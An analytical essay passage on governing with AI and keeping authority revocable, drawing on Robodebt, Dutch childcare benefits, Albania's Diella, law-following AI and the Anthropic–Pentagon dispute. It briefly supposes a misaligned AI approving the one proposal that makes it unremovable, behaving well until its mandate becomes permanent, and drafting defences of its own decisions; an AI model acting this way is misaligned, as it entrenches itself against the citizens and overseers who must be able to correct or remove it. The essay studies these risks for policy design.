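These comparisons mostly measure how often a judge or group is right, or how much it achieves. A government may care more about which mistakes it makes. Suppose a country considers 1,000 proposals, 10 of which would be ruinous. One judge is right 95 per cent of the time about good and ruinous proposals alike. Under an alternative system, three bodies are each right 80 per cent of the time, but a proposal passes only if all three approve it. The table shows the average results.

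| Who must approve | Good proposals rejected, out of 990 | Ruinous proposals approved, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one judge | 50 | 0.5 |
| Three independent bodies | 483 | 0.08 |
| Three bodies with correlated errors | 362 | 0.64 |
| The judge and the three independent bodies | 508 | 0.004 |

The three independent bodies are right about only 52 per cent of the proposals, far fewer than the judge, but they approve a ruinous one about a sixth as often. If approving a ruinous proposal does more than about 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the three bodies are the better choice despite being less accurate. Li and Hai prove more generally that as wrongly approving something becomes more harmful, the best rule never requires fewer votes for approval and may require more.

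The third row sets the correlation in their model to 0.6, about what they measured between different AI models. The three bodies then approve more ruinous proposals than the single judge does, despite their extra vetoes. This could happen if all branches of government relied on similar AI models.

An AI that approved fewer than 0.8 per cent of ruinous proposals would be both more accurate and safer than the three independent bodies. Adding it to them would still be safer than using it alone, as the last row shows for the 95 per cent judge, but the country would lose many good proposals.

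These figures also treat the judge's mistakes as random and evenly spread over the proposals. A misaligned AI might instead make only one mistake, approving the proposal that would make the AI impossible to remove, and this would barely lower its measured accuracy.

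## How authority given to an AI could be limited and taken back

Taking authority back from an AI requires a legal right to dismiss it, but people must also notice that it is failing, agree that it is, have the power to act, and be able to govern without it.

England met all four conditions in August 2020. The government had cancelled that summer's A-level exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had estimated. The model lowered about 39 per cent of those grades. Pupils got their results on 13 August, many lost university places, and the government dropped the model on 17 August. The reversal took only four days because families across the country learned of the harm on the same morning, ministers could change the grades, and the teachers' estimates were ready to use instead.

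### How the right to dismiss an AI wears away

Suppose a country lets an AI decide all claims for disability benefits, and parliament can remove the AI by a simple majority. In the first year, staff recheck a sample of its decisions and find few errors, so the ministry stops the rechecks to save money. From then on, the only figures on the AI's accuracy come from the AI itself. If it starts wrongly rejecting claims from people with a rare illness, the ministry might not notice.

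If a charity does notice, ministers may not agree that anything is wrong. Most claimants get their money faster than ever, and the people who lose out are few and live far apart. A minister can truthfully reply that the AI makes fewer mistakes than the old assessors did.

A parliament may be able to vote to remove an AI but have no way to switch it off. For example, a company may hold the model under a contract that runs for another six years, and the same system may pay the country's pensions. The staff who used to assess claims may have retired, with nobody trained to replace them. If dismissing the AI means that two million people go unpaid next month, few legislators will vote for it. People who can't manage without a system also have a reason to decide that its faults are tolerable.

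Skills may fade quickly when people rely on AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. These doctors were experienced, whereas an official who had never decided a claim would not have developed the skill in the first place.

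### Two benefits scandals

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary of the official inquiry, the scheme covered payments back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging". Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office only had yearly figures, so the scheme spread each year's income evenly across its fortnights. For example, a student might have earned A$13,000 in six months of full-time work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income. The scheme would calculate that she had earned A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. Unless she could prove with old payslips when she had earned the money, the government would tell her to repay benefits she had been entitled to.

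From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the claims with high scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, found that the algorithm counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor and gave officials no explanation for a high score. But the worst harm came from how people applied the law. The authority forced parents to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, for small mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this for years.

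| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People affected | More than 400,000 | About 26,000 parents by an early estimate, later more than 40,000 |
| Prominent public warning | Heavy criticism by the end of 2016 | A report by the national ombudsman in 2017 |
| Turning point | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| Who forced the change | Legal aid lawyers, with a case in the Federal Court | Parents, a lawyer, journalists and two legislators, before the court changed its reading of the law |
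| Political result | A royal commission, which reported in 2023 | The government resigned in January 2021 |

In Australia, people noticed the failure early, but the government wouldn't acknowledge it. Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses ministers of ignoring victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years, though that statement comes from the party that defeated them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says a tribunal ruled against income averaging numerous times while the scheme continued. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the government could accept the loss without appealing and send the same letter to everyone else. The Federal Court case threatened the whole scheme, and the government conceded the case.

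The delay was expensive. Mortgage Business puts Robodebt's unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. By June 2026 the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Canberra Daily's *Revealed* also links the scheme to a number of suicides, which money can't undo.

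Governments often respond to such scandals by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Green also thinks these policies help agencies adopt doubtful systems, because a human signature makes the system look safe and gives the agency somebody to blame. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then to get democratic approval. This would move the main check from a busy official to an institution that can reject the whole system. His evidence mostly predates AI that can answer an official's questions, which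 might be easier to oversee or better at persuading the official to agree with it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping citizens find government services online. He promised it would rid public tenders of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it.

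A year later Diella had done little governing. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, although it had promised that people could audit Diella's decisions. Prosecutors were also investigating the agency that built Diella. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) describes 19 procurement procedures worth up to about €59 million, in which prosecutors allege that officials and businessmen chose the winners in advance. The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama was still defending the project in September, when he told the United Nations that Diella would make the state more accountable.

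Diella provides almost no evidence about whether an AI could be a good minister. Although it has the title of minister, the prime minister controls it, so it belongs near the adviser end of the scale from adviser to irremovable ruler. The investigation also points to a problem that a much better AI would share. Even if an AI ranked bids perfectly, it would depend on the people who wrote the conditions of the tender, supplied the data and could change its instructions. If those people were corrupt, the AI would make their choices look honest.

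### From an averaging rule to a capable AI

Robodebt's central mistake was to divide a yearly income by 26. A capable, honest AI would probably have spotted this and told the minister. In that respect the scandal is poor evidence against government by AI, since it was people who ignored the warnings.

But the averaging rule's simplicity also helped to end it, because a lawyer could redo the sum on paper and show a judge where it went wrong. Nobody could do that with an AI's judgement about thousands of pages of medical records. A capable AI could also help defend its own decisions by drafting the minister's reply to critics and summarising the evidence for the tribunal. A government run by such an AI might therefore take longer to admit its mistakes, even if it made far fewer of them.

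The record is also incomplete, because automated systems that work well rarely make the news and nobody can count the failures that never came to light. Still, the two scandals show that an unlawful or unjust system can keep running for years after the warnings start, even in a country with courts, elections and a free press. In both cases, people outside the agency that ran the system finally stopped it.

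### Reasons, review and expiry dates

Caputo would control AI the way American law already controls agencies that know more than their overseers. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit if it delegates a question of great importance. The agency must consider the whole record and give its true reasons, not ones it thought of afterwards. Judges can tell whether an agency ignored half the studies on a pollution limit even if they can't tell whether the limit is correct. Since 2024 courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that give them their powers. Under the same rule, an AI could not decide the limits of its own mandate.

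This model guards against arbitrary decisions and against a mandate that slowly expands. It relies on the AI's stated reasons being the ones that produced the decision. When an agency invents a reason, its staff may have left emails that contradict it, or one of them may testify. An AI can easily write a plausible justification for nearly anything, and it may also have written the rest of the record. Caputo hopes that reading an AI's reasoning and inspecting its internal workings could provide better guarantees than people get from human agencies. That may be right, but the visible reasoning of frontier models has become less reliable. Review also achieves little if an agency can lose case after case without having to change its policy, as happened with Robodebt.

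A sunset clause on the AI's mandate would also be useful. But a legislature will renew the mandate every time if nobody else can do the work, so the country has to keep an alternative available.

One way to limit an AI's authority would be to withhold some decisions from it. An agency with 200,000 disability claims a year could give a random 4,000 to human assessors, and an independent tribunal could rehear those and another 4,000 that the AI had decided. Samples of that size could detect a difference in error rates of a little over one percentage point, and deciding the claims would keep some assessors in practice. But if the assessors are wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the AI in 4 per cent, about 240 more people a year would get a wrong first decision, though the tribunal should catch most of these errors. This method works for routine decisions that an agency makes in large numbers,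 but it wouldn't help with a decision to go to war, or with an AI that behaves well until its mandate becomes permanent.

### Several AIs with separate jobs

If power were divided among AIs, companies and public bodies, no single failure would put everything at risk. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This describes what the systems do, and they take no position on whether an AI is a person. They trace five kinds of power among the four actors, including economic power and power over what people know, and want each actor to check the others at several levels of government.

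The proposal addresses a gap, because a regulator that examines one product at a time may never ask how much power a system has altogether. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on a liberal democracy with working institutions. It also needs the fourth actor to be separate from the other three, but companies own the leading systems. If an AI were meant to check business, the business that trained it might really be doing the checking. An AI with a recognised place in the constitution could also be harder to remove than one that a ministry rents.

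A more familiar division would give the legislature, the courts and the executive an AI each. Mann (2026), in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, objects to letting a single algorithm define its own rules, carry them out and decide whether the results are acceptable. Separate systems would avoid this. The branches have already started to use AI. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a Colombian judge who used it for a ruling in 2023, an American appeals judge who consults it on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes, and a Brazilian law written entirely by AI. The essay accepts that independent judges may choose their own AI tools, but warns against one company's product spreading throughout the judiciary.

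That warning points to the main weakness, which is that three AIs protect people only if they don't share a flaw or an owner. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The executive could also buy a better system than the one meant to check it, because better AI usually takes more computing power and American courts receive well under 1 per cent of federal spending. A constitution could guarantee each branch a share of the computing power. It would also be wise to have different bodies choose the suppliers, and to leave the final decision in each branch to people with their own reasons to resist the other branches.

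### When an AI answers to one president

An AI that only one person could instruct or remove might concentrate power in that person, even if it were easy to remove. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how this might happen in the United States without any change to the constitution. According to the "unitary executive" theory, the president should control everything the executive branch does, but in practice nobody can supervise its nearly three million employees. An AI trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against the president's views. It could also predict what the president would think about subjects he or she had never considered, such as wetland permits or organic labels.

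Rozenshtein lists four other ways in which AI could expand presidential power. Constant AI-driven attacks could make emergency powers permanent. Government messages could drown out everyone else's. The government could keep military AI secret when it is already hard to understand. Finally, the government could use AI to enforce every law against everyone. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore most minor offences, so using AI to punish all of them would make the law much harsher than Congress intended, even if its text stayed the same.

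The democratic argument for this kind of control is that voters choose the president, so an official who stalls a lawful policy frustrates their choice. Rozenshtein rejects this argument because independent officials and expert dissent may help prevent tyranny. Both arguments have some force. Officials' freedom to stall protected bad policies as well as good ones, and losing it would matter less if Congress and the courts were strong enough to act as the check instead.

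Rozenshtein is less confident about remedies than about the danger. Congress could require the executive to get its approval before deploying highly capable AI, but the president could veto the bill. An inspector general for AI could become too close to the agencies it inspects. Officials who must approve an AI's decisions might approve them all.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces the soldiers and clerks who might have refused an illegal order, developers could train the AI to refuse instead. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* includes this measure, called "law-following AI". Forethought points out that alignment doesn't solve this problem, because an AI that perfectly served a leader staging a coup would be a disaster. A weaker version would only require the AI to refuse to help overthrow the constitutional order.

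Robodebt is a good test of the idea. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging didn't fit the legislation. An AI that took the law seriously might have refused to send the letters, but not if its developers had trained it to accept the department's view of what the law allowed. Forethought lists related unsettled questions, such as which laws the AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break one.

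Refusing unlawful orders also fails to stop a government that changes the law first, as Hungary's did. An AI that enforced its own reading of the constitution would act as a supreme court whose rulings no one could appeal. It might be safer for the AI to pause and refer a doubtful order to a human court, though in an emergency people could die during the delay. Neither refusal nor referral to a court would work if the leader can order a new version of the AI that is trained not to refuse.

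Forethought therefore combines refusal with outside oversight. It proposes requiring the government to log its use of AI, having suspicious behaviour reported automatically to a court or a congressional committee, letting whistleblowers in national security talk to Congress, and limiting how much autonomous force one person can command. Forethought expects AI to be easier to audit than people because it leaves records of its work. But logs are only useful if somebody outside the executive can read them, and outsiders have the least access to classified programmes. Forethought also admits that some rules would slow the adoption of AI, which matters to a democracy with armed rivals.

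Its most practical point is that Congress, which passes few laws, could put limits on AI in the bills it has to pass every year for the military and the intelligence agencies. At present only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could withdraw it at any time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to the state could also refuse to let the state use it for certain purposes. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin of a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's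 speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

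The government's argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can forbid surveillance this year could next year forbid a policy that voters had chosen. An army also can't rely on a weapon that its supplier might alter, and the appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

A government's promise to use AI only lawfully means little where few laws cover its use, or where the executive interprets the law in secret. A company's refusal is then one of the few checks left, but a weak one, because the government can buy from a competitor. The company also may not know what its model is doing, since, as Forethought notes, contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data. Limits written by Congress would be better than limits written by the executive or a company, because they would bind every supplier and voters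 could change them.

The court's reasoning also gives a government a reason to shut outsiders out of the AI it depends on. Each time a government does so, fewer people can take away the AI's authority.

### What developers have published

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. It treats giving them high-stakes power that nobody can take back as a much larger step, which calls for extreme caution and which it wants to avoid for now where possible. The constitution also tells Claude never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and to refuse such requests, as soldiers and officials have sometimes done, even if Anthropic makes them.

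OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it would avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, the company says that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped.

These principles are evidence against the claim that the companies openly plan to hand over government, but they are limited as safeguards. Anthropic's phrase "for now" leaves open a later transfer. Its constitution covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones, which could include models for governments. Training may not make a model follow the principles in every situation. The companies also wrote these documents themselves and can change them without anyone else's approval.

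### Handing over in stages

A country could also transfer authority gradually and stop if something went wrong. The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, which would let each country become confident that its systems are safe without fearing that the other will race ahead. Both countries would ban rapid, automated acceleration of AI research and make research far more transparent. By the end, people would rely on AIs for many of the hardest remaining problems, and one author thinks people should in practice mostly hand off to the AIs at that point.

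The plan guards against a rushed handover to an AI that nobody understands. Ten more years would allow much more testing, and an early mistake would do less damage. But the plan depends on two rival governments keeping a bargain for a decade and on each being able to detect cheating. It also depends on good behaviour at one stage being evidence of good behaviour at the next, which becomes doubtful once the AI has enough power to resist removal. The AIs would also need to be very good at philosophy as well as engineering, which the same author concedes may be difficult and may not happen by default.

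Readers of Astral Codex Ten also objected that whoever decides how fast AI may advance could abuse that power to create scarcity, reward friends or raid opponents. One argued that fighting concentrated power with more of it would do more harm than the original problem. Another replied that the practical problems weren't so different from those of nuclear treaties with Russia. That is reasonable, although those treaties limited a few kinds of weapon, while an AI deal would control a technology that nearly every business uses. Windows on Theory similarly compares centralised routes to a decentralised future with bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule. Giving several bodies the power to set the pace, for fixed terms, would reduce this danger but make the deal harder to run.

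Giving an AI authority in stages is most useful while each stage can be reversed. A country that let an AI run hospital scheduling, then the health budget, then all public spending could test at every step whether it could still go back, for example by running a region without the AI for a month. If the region couldn't cope, the country would know it had given away more than it meant to, and could rebuild the missing skills before going further. It couldn't run such a test for the final step, which makes the AI's authority irrevocable.
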